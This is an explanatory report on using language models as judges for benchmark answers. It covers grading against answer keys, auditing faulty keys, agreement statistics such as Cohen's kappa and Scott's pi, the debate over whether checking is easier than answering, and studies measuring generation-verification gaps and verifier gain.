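# Using a strong model to check benchmark answers when an answer key exists

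## What the judge is asked to do

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare AI models. Each item has a question, sometimes with an image, and an answer key, which is the answer that the benchmark's builders stored as correct. Papers also call the key the reference answer, gold answer or ground truth. A model's score is the share of items on which its response agrees with the key.

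A short program can usually check a multiple-choice response against the answer key, since the response only has to name a letter. For free-form answers, many benchmark builders now use a judge, which is another language model, or a vision-language model if the item has an image. Some builders also use judges to find wrong answers in the key itself.

### Why comparing strings is not enough

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reprints a question from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. The problem is to find the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen gas doubles its volume in an isothermal reversible expansion. The answer in the key is 0 J/K, but a model that wasn't shown the options answered 2.89 J/K. The model calculated only the entropy gained by the gas, which is about 2.88 J/K. The key is right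 because the total also includes the surroundings, which lose the same amount in a reversible process.

Suppose another model answers "zero", "0" or "there is no net change". Each agrees with the key, but none matches it exactly. A looser test that checks only whether the response contains the key would wrongly accept "10 J/K", because it contains "0 J/K". Exact matching also fails on names. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 paper on forecasting questions, gives the example of a key that reads "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and a response that reads "the FBI". In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) compared exact matching with human graders on 400 trivia questions and found that it agreed with the humans 26 percentage points less than the humans agreed with one another.

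Programs that compare formulas do better than plain string matching, but they also miss equivalent answers. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found one that gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) when the key was √6P/18, which is the same value with top and bottom multiplied by √6. The grader also needs to know the question, because an equivalent answer can still be wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, point out that if the question asks for an expression in its simplest form, a grader should reject an equivalent formula that the model left unsimplified.

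Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) began the systematic study of model judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They mostly used the judges to choose between chatbot answers to questions that had no key. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. On mathematics problems, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one.

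Many pipelines combine exact matching with a judge. For its search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) runs exact matching first and calls a judge only when the match fails, to recover correct answers that are worded differently from the key. The judge can therefore raise a score but never lower it. If it is too lenient, it can credit wrong answers, but if it is too strict, it can at worst leave a string-matching error uncorrected.

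### Three jobs

Builders use the word "judge" for three different jobs.

| Job | What the judge sees | What it has to decide | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading against the key | Question, key, candidate answer | Does the candidate answer say the same as the key? | Match or no match |
| Key audit | Question, image if there is one, key | Is the key correct and the question clear? | Keep or remove, often with the kind of fault |
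| Judging without a key | Question, candidate answer | Is the candidate answer correct? | Correct or incorrect |

In **grading against the key**, the judge compares the response with the key. Chandak and colleagues instruct it to check only whether the two match in the context of the question, and add that it need not assess whether the response is correct. The response must contain at least as much information as the key, and may be more specific ("Labrador" where the key has "dog"). A number must be within 1% of the key, measured as the difference divided by the mean of the two values. For 2.89 against 0 that ratio is 200%, so the judge can fail the nitrogen response without knowing any thermodynamics. *CorpusQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about very large document collections, instructs the judge not to try to solve the problem.

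The wording of the judge's instructions can change which answers pass. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reproduces a grading prompt for science olympiad problems that shows the judge only the response's answer and the key. The prompt allows numbers to differ only by rounding to one decimal place, so a response of 251 against a key of 250 would fail there but pass under the 1% rule. Without the question, the judge also cannot check whether a simplified expression was required.

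The form of the verdict varies too. Chandak and colleagues ask the judge for a 0 or a 1. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of early-grade literacy, requires a yes-or-no verdict with a written justification, which lets its builders see why two judges disagree. Liu and colleagues add a third verdict, "invalid", for responses that break off or repeat themselves, for refusals, and for items whose question or key is faulty.

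In **judging without a key**, the judge has to know or work out the answer. Chandak and colleagues prompt the judge to say whether, to the best of its knowledge, the response answers the question correctly. Their prompt keeps the 1% rule for numbers, but the judge must supply the number to measure from. On the nitrogen item, the verdict now depends on whether the judge notices the word "total". A judge that repeats the model's calculation will also get 2.88 J/K and pass a wrong answer.

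A **key audit** does not require a candidate answer from a model under test. In *DatBench* (2026), a cleaned-up collection of tests for vision-language models, the judge receives the image, the question and the key, and returns three true-or-false flags (image resolution too low, key wrong, question ambiguous) with a one-sentence reason. A judge that overlooks the word "total" in the nitrogen item would flag the key as wrong, and the benchmark would lose a sound question. A more careful judge might still flag the question as ambiguous, because a reader could take "total change" to mean the whole change in the gas.

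### Two meanings of "the ground truth is known"

The judge sees the answer key in both grading and auditing, but the phrase "the judge knows the ground truth" means something different in each.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as one in which the judge receives a question, a key and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct according to the key. If the MMLU-Pro key were mistakenly 5 J/K instead of 0, a judge that followed its instructions would pass a response of 5 J/K and fail a response of 0. The error would be in the benchmark, not in the judge's grading. In practice, judges do not always follow the key. When Lee and colleagues deliberately replaced keys with wrong ones, many judges rejected responses that matched the replacement, though GPT-5 did so far less than the older GPT-4o.

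In an audit the key has no such authority, because the builders are checking whether it is correct. Showing the judge 0 J/K under the label "ground truth" gives it only a candidate answer, which it must check by working through the physics or looking the answer up. An audit is therefore close to judging without a key, with the key itself as the candidate answer. The label also adds a risk, because a judge that defers to it will keep every wrong key.

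Answer keys can be wrong. Land (2026) observes in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that benchmark builders freeze their labels at release and that later benchmarks copy them, errors included.

The two jobs also differ in who can check the judge's work. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, two authors checked a judge's grading by hand. They report that they didn't need legal expertise because they had the official answer beside each response. Ansari and colleagues audited the items in six physics benchmarks and had to match each problem to a physicist in its subfield. They covered only 56 of the 70 problems in one benchmark because they didn't have enough people or expertise.

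Their audit also shows what goes wrong when a benchmark does not separate the two questions. The reviewers first asked whether the question was well posed and the key correct, and only then whether the model's answer was right. Of 308 apparent model errors, they attributed 194 to the question or the key, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. These proportions describe a strong model's failures, not the share of faulty items in a whole benchmark, because for four of the six benchmarks the reviewers looked only at questions on which every attempt had failed.

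Grading can reveal problems with an answer key even when nobody is checking the key. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* reports that, during development, many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list of accepted answers. A judge that strictly follows such a list will keep marking correct answers wrong until someone fixes the list. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a choice between judges that have only the key, which inherit its gaps, and judges without a key, which tend to credit wrong answers.

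### The four outcomes of a verdict

A judge either passes or fails a candidate answer, and the answer is either correct or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. *Beyond Case Law* reports all four for a judge that graded GPT-4o's answers, with human verdicts as the standard. Scaled to 1,000 answers, the published percentages give these counts:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
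| Judge passes | 612 | 9 | 621 |
| Judge fails | 108 | 271 | 379 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The usual measures divide one count by another:

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accept rate | Share of wrong answers that the judge passes | 9 / 280 | 3.2% |
| False reject rate | Share of correct answers that the judge fails | 108 / 720 | 15.0% |
| Precision | Share of passed answers that are correct | 612 / 621 | 98.6% |
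| Recall | Share of correct answers that the judge passes | 612 / 720 | 85.0% |
| Raw agreement | Share of all verdicts that match the human ones | (612 + 271) / 1,000 | 88.3% |

Recall is 100% minus the false reject rate, so either can be calculated from the other. This judge is strict and tended to fail answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than the key. A human would have passed them.

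Precision depends on the share of answers that are correct as well as on the judge. If the same judge, with the same two error rates, graded a much weaker model that got only 100 of 1,000 questions right, it would pass 85 of the correct answers and about 29 of the 900 wrong ones. Its precision would fall from 98.6% to about 75%. The false accept and false reject rates are safer to apply to other benchmarks, though they can also vary with the kind of question.

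An audit also has four possible outcomes, but for items rather than answers. The judge can correctly keep a sound item or remove a faulty one. It can also keep a faulty item (a missed error) or remove a sound one (a wrongful discard). The term "false positive" can be confusing here because in grading it normally means passing a wrong answer, while in the *DatBench* prompt it means discarding a valid item.

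### Agreement corrected for chance

Raw agreement overstates how well a judge grades when most answers receive the same verdict. In the legal example, a program that marked every answer correct without reading it would agree with the humans 72% of the time. Guessing also raises agreement. Chandak and colleagues note that a grader that can assess only 60% of responses and tosses a coin for the rest will reach 80%.

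Two common statistics correct for this. Both have the form

(p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The statistics differ in how they calculate p_e.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement using each rater's own pass rate. The judge passed 62.1% of the answers and the humans passed 72.0%, so by chance both would pass an answer with probability 0.621 × 0.720 and both would fail it with probability 0.379 × 0.280. The expected chance agreement is the sum, 0.553. The observed agreement was 0.883, so kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or 0.74. The two human raters in *Beyond Case Law* had a kappa of 0.88 with each other.

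**Scott's pi** assumes that both raters have the same pass rate, which is estimated as the average of their observed rates. Here the average is 67.05%, so p_e is 0.6705² + 0.3295², or 0.558. Pi is then 0.735 and kappa is 0.738, so both round to 0.74.

Kappa and pi differ when the raters' pass rates differ. For the program that passes everything, kappa is exactly 0, while pi is −0.16. Thakur and colleagues used kappa in an early version of their study, then changed to pi because kappa includes the difference between the raters' pass rates in its estimate of chance agreement, and they wanted to detect, among other things, judges that are too lenient or too strict overall. In their trivia data, judges with more than 90% raw agreement could give a model a score more than 10 points away from the human score. Where pi was above 0.8, the gap was at most about 5 points.

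When raw agreement is high but kappa is low, the judges have usually given one verdict much more often than the other. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), which tests how models adapt to context, two judges agreed on whether outcomes were correct in 90.8% of cases, but kappa was only 0.453. Solving the kappa formula for p_e, the agreement expected by chance, gives about 83%.

Neither statistic measures accuracy, and agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than agreement with careful humans. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), where models judge how AI agents use software tools, pairs of judges agreed on 79.1% of verdicts when they had the key and 92.6% when they did not. Kappa was also higher without the key, at 0.559 compared with 0.419. The paper attributes the increase to the wording of the prompt, which narrowed the range of verdicts, rather than to genuine consensus.

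## Why checking might be easier than answering

A judge that has no answer key, or is checking the key itself, has to work out whether an answer is correct. People often defend using models this way by arguing that checking an answer is easier than producing one, so a model could judge answers well even on questions it often gets wrong. Checking is easier for some problems but not others, depending largely on what information in the question the judge can check the answer against.

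### Problems with solutions that are quick to check

Solving a Sudoku puzzle, for example, can take many false starts. To check a completed grid, a program only has to confirm that the printed digits are unchanged and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9.

Factoring is a more extreme case. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product. This is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that difficulty, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication.

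Solving a satisfiability problem means finding values for true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. To check one, a program substitutes the values and evaluates the formula.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei extends the idea beyond mathematics. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Wei also cites BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Answering one can mean browsing hundreds of websites, but a checker with a proposed answer can search for it directly to see whether it meets the question's conditions.

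Computer scientists have a precise version of this contrast. A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

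Checking a proposed answer can take far less work than finding one. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, illustrates this with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list takes 44,850 lookups, one for each pair. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and Fortnow knows of no method that is much faster. This problem is NP-complete, as are satisfiability and tens of thousands of others, which means that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. A program can check a proposed solution to any of these problems in polynomial time, but if P and NP are different, as Fortnow believes, no program can solve them in polynomial time.

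### What P versus NP does not settle

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. In October 2026 OpenAI released manuscripts that solved 372 open problems in mathematics, but Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought the question closer to an answer. Later that month OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Moon's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026). The hypothesis states, roughly, that the time needed to solve satisfiability problems must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Disproving it made the difference between solving and checking smaller than many theorists had assumed, but solving could still take longer than polynomial time.

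A proof that P and NP differ would rule out a fast method for satisfiability but not for factoring, which is not known to be NP-complete.

The theory also describes how running time grows in the worst case as problems get larger, so we can conclude little from it about a single exam question of fixed size. Fortnow points out that even if P equals NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use, and that even if they differ, existing software could handle the cases people care about. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), he notes that good tools can already solve or closely approximate many practical cases of NP-complete problems.

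By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check. The theory therefore cannot be used to show that a given benchmark item is easy to check, which is its most important limit for benchmarks. It also covers only claims that a proposed solution works. Cook notes that showing that no solution exists is usually harder, because it is difficult to know when one has looked hard enough.

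Many ordinary questions include a claim that is harder to check, such as that a list is complete or that no better solution exists. Suppose an item asks for all real solutions of x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0, and the candidate answer is "1 and 2". Substitution confirms both values, but the answer is wrong because 3 is also a solution. Similarly, it is easy to measure the length of a proposed route through twenty cities but much harder to confirm that no shorter route exists. For some optimisation problems, the solver can also produce a certificate, extra information that lets anyone quickly confirm that the solution is the best possible. However, a benchmark usually stores only the final answer, so the checker would not have the certificate.

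Finally, complexity theory counts the steps of a program that makes no mistakes, but a language model can make a mistake in any of the 27 tests of a Sudoku grid. If the model writes and runs a short program to do the tests, checking becomes easier than solving in practice as well as in theory.

### The dispute over expertise

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the broadest version of the claim. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* reports that he has sometimes summarised his view as "verification is easier than generation". The post's author suspects that Christiano holds the stronger view that checking solutions is generally easy, and disagrees with that view.

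People who think checking is easier than answering argue that it is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to test a graphics chip than to build one. They say the same of software, as long as the reviewer can run the program, get a clear explanation of it and see good tests. A judge that audits an answer key has less to work with, often only a question and a short answer.

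Critics reply that expertise is an exception, because in many fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask, and a person who doesn't know them can't check an expert's work. One response is that even someone with no hacking skill can more easily see whether a hack works than invent one. The critics answer that a good programmer also considers whether other people can understand and change the code, which an outsider may not think to ask.

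They also argue that confirming that a program has no bugs can be as hard as writing a correct one. The checker first needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and writing that can take as much work as writing the program. Wei partly agrees, saying that for some data-processing programs, understanding someone else's code and confirming that it works takes as long as writing the program from scratch.

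The nitrogen item from MMLU-Pro is a small example of the expertise problem. To find the mistake in the answer 2.89 J/K, the judge has to ask whether the surroundings count, the same question the solver needed to ask.

Subtle errors can survive expert checking. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before someone found the flaw. Critics add that checking is even harder when someone has designed an answer to deceive. Supporters respond that a person who tries to build hardware that merely looks useful will usually end up building useful hardware, because a convincing fake is harder to make than useful hardware. They also think recognising a good argument against a fake is easier than making the fake.

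Deception is relevant to exam questions because the wrong options in a multiple-choice test are chosen to look plausible and might mislead a judge that reviews them. An error in the answer key is usually unintentional, but it can be just as convincing.

Another participant in this debate agreed that checking is much easier than producing but doubted that it is easy enough. This objection matters most for benchmarks, because a model might check answers better than it produces them and still remove too many sound items or keep too many faulty ones. The benchmark's builder needs to know the model's error rates as a checker, and comparing its checking with its answering does not provide them.

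### Why it depends on the question and the job

Chandak and colleagues give an example in which grading is easier without a key. The question asks for a graph, meaning a set of points joined by links, that contains a cycle, or closed loop. A program can check a response directly by following the links and noting whether it returns to a point by a new route. A judge grading against a key has to decide whether the response is the same graph as the stored one under different labels, which is the graph isomorphism problem. Two graphs with ten points each can be matched up in 3,628,800 ways, although good algorithms avoid trying them all.

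Chandak and colleagues describe graph isomorphism as NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, but nobody has shown this. *Geometric Complexity Theory and Graph Isomorphism* (2026) lists it among the few problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm and are not known to be NP-complete, and *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (2026) describes its status in the same way. Because graph isomorphism is in NP, it would be NP-complete if it were NP-hard.

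The best algorithms for graph isomorphism also run in close to polynomial time. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (2026) proves that two graphs with n points can be tested for isomorphism in time at most n raised to a multiple of log n. If graph isomorphism were NP-hard, satisfiability would have an algorithm with this kind of running time too. In practice, programs can often compare graphs quickly.

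The example still works, but for the simpler reason that the question has infinitely many correct answers. If the key is a triangle and the response is a square, the response is correct, but a judge that accurately compares the two will mark it wrong. Better graph matching wouldn't fix that, so the builder would have to replace the key with a test for cycles.

When a question asks for a recalled fact, the judge has nothing to calculate or substitute. If the item asks for a minor composer's birth year and the candidate answer is 1743, the judge either knows the year or has to look it up. Seeing the candidate might help it remember, and it could reject a year that is impossible for the composer's period, but neither is a reliable check. BrowseComp answers are easier to check because the questions state conditions that the judge can search for, but a judge without a search tool loses that advantage.

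Some image questions are also hardly easier to check than to answer. To check whether a photograph shows 17 people, the judge has to count them. Wei describes a similar case in arithmetic, where checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them.

| Question | Checking the answer directly | Comparing it with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Complete this Sudoku | Test the rows, columns and boxes | Compare 81 digits |
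| Give a graph that contains a cycle | Look for a loop | Can fail correct graphs that differ from the key |
| Find all real solutions of an equation | Substitute each one, then look for missing solutions | Compare two short lists |
| In what year was this composer born? | Remember the year or look it up | Compare two numbers |
| How many people are in the photograph? | Count them again | Compare two numbers |

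Producing an answer can even be easier than checking one when many answers are correct. Chandak and colleagues give the example of producing two graphs that are not isomorphic. A model can choose two graphs with different numbers of links, but a checker has to handle any pair, including pairs that differ only in subtle ways. Checking can still be easy when many answers are correct. If the task is to name an odd number, the checker only needs to look at the last digit.

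Wei adds that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. An answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial to check with the answer key, and good tests do much the same for a program. This is a strong argument for grading against the key, but it doesn't justify auditing the key, because then the key's own answer is in doubt.

### The score of a judge that only solves and compares

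Chandak and colleagues note that when a question has only one correct answer, a model that can solve it can also check it. The model solves the question itself and passes a candidate answer only if it matches the model's own. A judge that works this way has no separate skill at checking, so its score is a useful baseline.

Let s be the share of items that the judge solves correctly, and let m be the chance that its answer is the same as a wrong candidate answer. Assume that it compares answers without error and that s is the same whether the candidate is correct or wrong. It then passes correct candidates with probability s and fails wrong ones with probability 1 − m. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates:

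balanced checking accuracy = (s + 1 − m) / 2

In grading terms, the false reject rate is 1 − s and the false accept rate is m. A judge that tosses a coin has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, regardless of the share of correct candidates.

If s is 0.7 and m is 0.1, the balanced checking accuracy is (0.7 + 0.9) / 2, or 0.80. The model answers only 70% of questions correctly, but it reaches 80% on checking just by answering the questions and comparing its answers with the ones being checked. A checking score above the solving score therefore does not show that checking is easier.

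In fact, this baseline can never be below s. The judge can only agree with a wrong candidate when its own answer is wrong, so m is at most 1 − s. At that maximum, the formula gives exactly s. The format of the questions affects how far the baseline rises above it:

| Situation | s | m | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Four options, with the judge's errors spread evenly over the wrong ones | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
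| Free-form answers, with no shared errors | 0.7 | 0 | 0.85 |

The judge is more likely to repeat the mistakes in wrong candidates that come from the judge itself or a similar model. With free-form answers and an m of 0.2, the baseline falls from 0.85 to 0.75.

A fair test of whether checking is easier has to measure s and m on the same items and determine whether the judge beats the baseline. It should also allow equal effort for solving and checking. If the judge can reason for ten minutes when checking, its solving accuracy should be measured on ten-minute attempts too.

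Balanced accuracy can also make a poor auditor look good. Suppose that 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 keys are wrong, and that a judge with s = 0.7 and m = 0.1 removes every item on which it disagrees with the key. It would remove 45 of the 50 faulty items but also 285 of the 950 sound ones, so about 86% of the removed items would be sound.

### Two meanings of the generation-verification gap

Researchers often call the difference between producing and checking answers a generation-verification gap. The term has two main meanings, and a large gap is a good sign for the judge's accuracy under one and a bad sign under the other.

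*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the improvement a model gains by filtering its answers with its own verdicts. Suppose a model produces 100 answers and 60 are correct. It then judges them and passes 48 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Of the 60 answers it passes, 80% are correct, up from 60% before filtering, so the gap is 20 percentage points. A larger gap means that the model's verdicts are more useful for selecting its answers.

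A model can produce even this gap without any special skill at checking. Suppose it instead solves each question a second time and keeps only the answers on which both attempts agree. If each attempt is correct 60% of the time, independently of the other, and the second repeats a wrong first answer 10% of the time, then out of 100 questions the model keeps 36 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. Its accuracy on the answers it keeps is 90%, which is 30 points higher than its accuracy on all 100 first attempts. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard questions.

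Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use "generation-verification gap" to mean how far a real verifier falls short of a perfect one. Suppose a model writes ten answers to each question, and at least one is correct for 90% of the questions. A perfect verifier would choose a correct answer whenever there was one, and would score 90%. If a real verifier chooses a correct answer for only 75% of the questions, the gap is 15 points. In this sense, a larger gap means that the verifier more often misses a correct answer that was available. The gap can also grow when the verifier stays the same, because writing more answers per question raises a perfect verifier's score.

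## Experiments that compare checking with answering

Several research groups have measured how well the same models answer questions and check answers. When checking, the model normally sees the question and a candidate answer but not the key, which the researchers use afterwards to score its judgments. The results are therefore evidence about judging without a key and, less directly, about key audits. They provide little evidence about grading against the key.

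### Filtering a model's own answers

Song and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap, which they define as the accuracy a model gains by filtering its own answers. They used base models (trained to predict text but not to follow instructions) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 responses to every question in two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (1,320 school-level word problems) and MATH (5,000 harder problems), and then judged each response once.

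The researchers asked the model for verdicts in several ways. Sometimes it labelled a response correct or incorrect straight away, and the researchers used its probability for "correct" as the score. Sometimes it reasoned before giving a score from 1 to 10. It also compared responses two at a time in a knockout tournament.

The smallest models, Qwen-2 0.5B (half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model) and Llama-2 7B, showed no gain under nearly every method. Their gap was zero or less, even though they could answer some of the questions.

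Song and colleagues also found that the relative gap grows with pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model on text. The relative gap is the gain on each question divided by the largest possible gain. For a rise from 60% to 80%, the absolute gap is 20 points, but the relative gap is 50% because the model has recovered half of the missing 40 points. When the judge reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. The absolute gap showed no similar trend.

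The result also depended heavily on which model checked which. These are the changes in accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points, when Qwen-2 models labelled responses directly:

| Answers written by | Checked by Qwen-2 0.5B | Checked by Qwen-2 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | +3.4 | +24.9 |
| Qwen-2 72B | −4.1 | +2.4 |

The 72B model was useful for filtering the small model's answers but helped little when it filtered its own, partly because a model with high accuracy has less room to improve.

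### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a similar measure, which they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

The solver is the model that writes the answers, and precision is the share of passed answers that are correct. The gain is the expected improvement if the solver keeps answering until the judge passes an answer. Lu and colleagues tested the formula on 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per question. It predicted the actual improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

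Suppose the solver's accuracy is 60%, and the judge passes 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, the judge passes 540 of the 600 correct ones and 120 of the 400 wrong ones. Precision is 540 / 660, or 82%, a gain of 22 points over the solver's accuracy.

In the earlier example, just solving each question twice gave a gain of 30 points from the same starting accuracy, so a gain of 22 points is not good evidence that the judge has a skill the solver lacks.

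The gain can also be written in terms of the judge's two rates. If a is the solver's accuracy, t is the share of correct answers that the judge passes and f is the share of wrong answers that it passes, then

gain = a(1 − a)(t − f) / (at + (1 − a)f)

The gain is positive whenever t is larger than f, so any judge that is even slightly better than guessing will produce one. Its size depends on the solver as well as the judge. Here is the same judge, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, paired with four solvers:

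| Solver accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| 30% | 56% | 26 points |
| 60% | 82% | 22 points |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |

This measure can also mislead a benchmark builder because it doesn't show how many correct answers a judge rejects. A judge that passes only 9% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones has the same precision as the judge in the example, and so the same gain. Someone who can keep asking the solver for new answers can still use this judge, but will need more attempts. The same judge would fail 91% of the correct answers if used to grade a benchmark and, with the same error rates, would throw out 91% of the sound items if used to audit keys.

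### Which tasks gain from checking

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, ranging from 0.5B to 72B parameters. In a prompt that contained no answer key, they asked the judge to act as a teacher evaluating a student's answer and to reason step by step before choosing "correct" or "incorrect".

The nine benchmarks fell into two groups:

| Benchmark | Task | Gain from checking |
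|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Fill 12 blank cells in a 9×9 grid | Higher |
| 3SAT | Satisfy a logical formula with up to eight variables | Higher |
| GSM8K | School-level word problems | Higher |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | Higher |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply two 4×4 matrices | Lower |
| CSQA | Commonsense questions | Lower |
| GPQA | Specialist science questions | Lower |
| MMLU (STEM) | Science and mathematics exam questions | Lower |
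| MMLU (social sciences) | Social science exam questions | Lower |

Lu and colleagues use complexity theory to explain the Sudoku and 3SAT results, since solutions to both are quick to check. But the puzzles in the experiment are small. Eight true-or-false variables have only 256 combinations, so the difference between polynomial and exponential time hardly matters, although checking one combination is still much less work than trying many.

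They contrast these puzzles with matrix multiplication, which they say offers no such shortcut. Multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector does check a product without recalculating it, but for two 4×4 matrices this takes 48 multiplications instead of 64, so their point stands for problems of this size.

For the science, social science and commonsense questions, they argue that checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. This is plausible, but the question format may also contribute. CSQA, GPQA and MMLU are multiple-choice benchmarks, so a judge that solves a question wrongly has a fair chance of choosing the same wrong option as the solver. Two wrong answers to a word problem are less likely to match. Format cannot explain everything, because matrix multiplication problems also have free-form answers and gained little.

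Across the benchmarks, judges were generally more accurate on tasks where solvers were also more accurate. AIME was an exception, and Lu and colleagues suggest that some models had been trained on similar problems.

Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, and larger when the solver came from a different family. Recent reasoning models gained close to nothing from checking their own work, which looks inconsistent with Song and colleagues' finding that the relative gap grows with compute. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the models already checking while they solve. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 family's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek family's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 outputs. If this explanation is right, the solving score already includes the benefit of a round of checking, and an extra round would catch fewer errors.

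### Why strong models' mistakes are harder to catch

Verifier gain depends on both the judge's skill and the solver's accuracy. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the two effects by measuring how many correct and how many wrong responses each judge accepted as correct. They had 14 open models, with 2B to 72B parameters, and GPT-4o each answer questions and judge responses. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 exam questions from MMLU-Pro and 901 problems that required reasoning about ordinary language. The judge saw the whole written solution but not the answer key.

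Judges accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier problems. How often they caught wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty and depended much more on which model had made the mistake. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues restricted this comparison to problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difference cannot be explained by the stronger model failing only on harder problems.

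One of their examples shows how this happens. Two people each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the question asks for the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both choose odd primes (25 of the 36 outcomes) or both choose 2 (one outcome), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then included the odd sums as well and gave the probability as 100%. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the response.

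GPT-4o made a subtler mistake on the same problem. It stated that both numbers had to be odd, which leaves out the case where both people choose 2, and the rest of its solution followed from that. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the false step in its own explanation and marked the response correct. Qwen had reached the right answer when it judged the weaker model, so solving the problem first and comparing answers would probably have caught the error.

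A judge that solves the problem before grading can still reject a correct answer if its own solution is wrong. In another example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball back. Bob chooses from six balls, two of them the same colour, and the bags match if he returns either of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. A small Qwen model answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, as the judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected it.

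Errors like this could explain why judges scored below chance on the hardest language-reasoning problems, some of which have only three possible answers. Suppose a judge always solves those three-answer problems wrongly and compares its answer with the candidate. It will reject every correct candidate. It will also pass half of the wrong ones, because its own answer is one of the two wrong options. In the formula for the solve-and-compare baseline, s is 0 and m is 0.5, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

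Models that solved more problems were generally better judges, but this depended on the difficulty of the problems. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose steadily with solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 0.65, even for the strongest models in the study. Two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict were better at catching errors on easier problems, but they too caught fewer of the strong models' mistakes.

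These scores are accurate only if the benchmark's keys are right, and the key in at least one published example is debatable. According to the premises, platypuses are mammals, and the question is whether it follows that they are reptiles. The key is "uncertain", presumably because no premise rules out a mammal being a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was "no", so it rejected a response that matched the key. The study counts this as a judging error, though many readers would agree with the judge.

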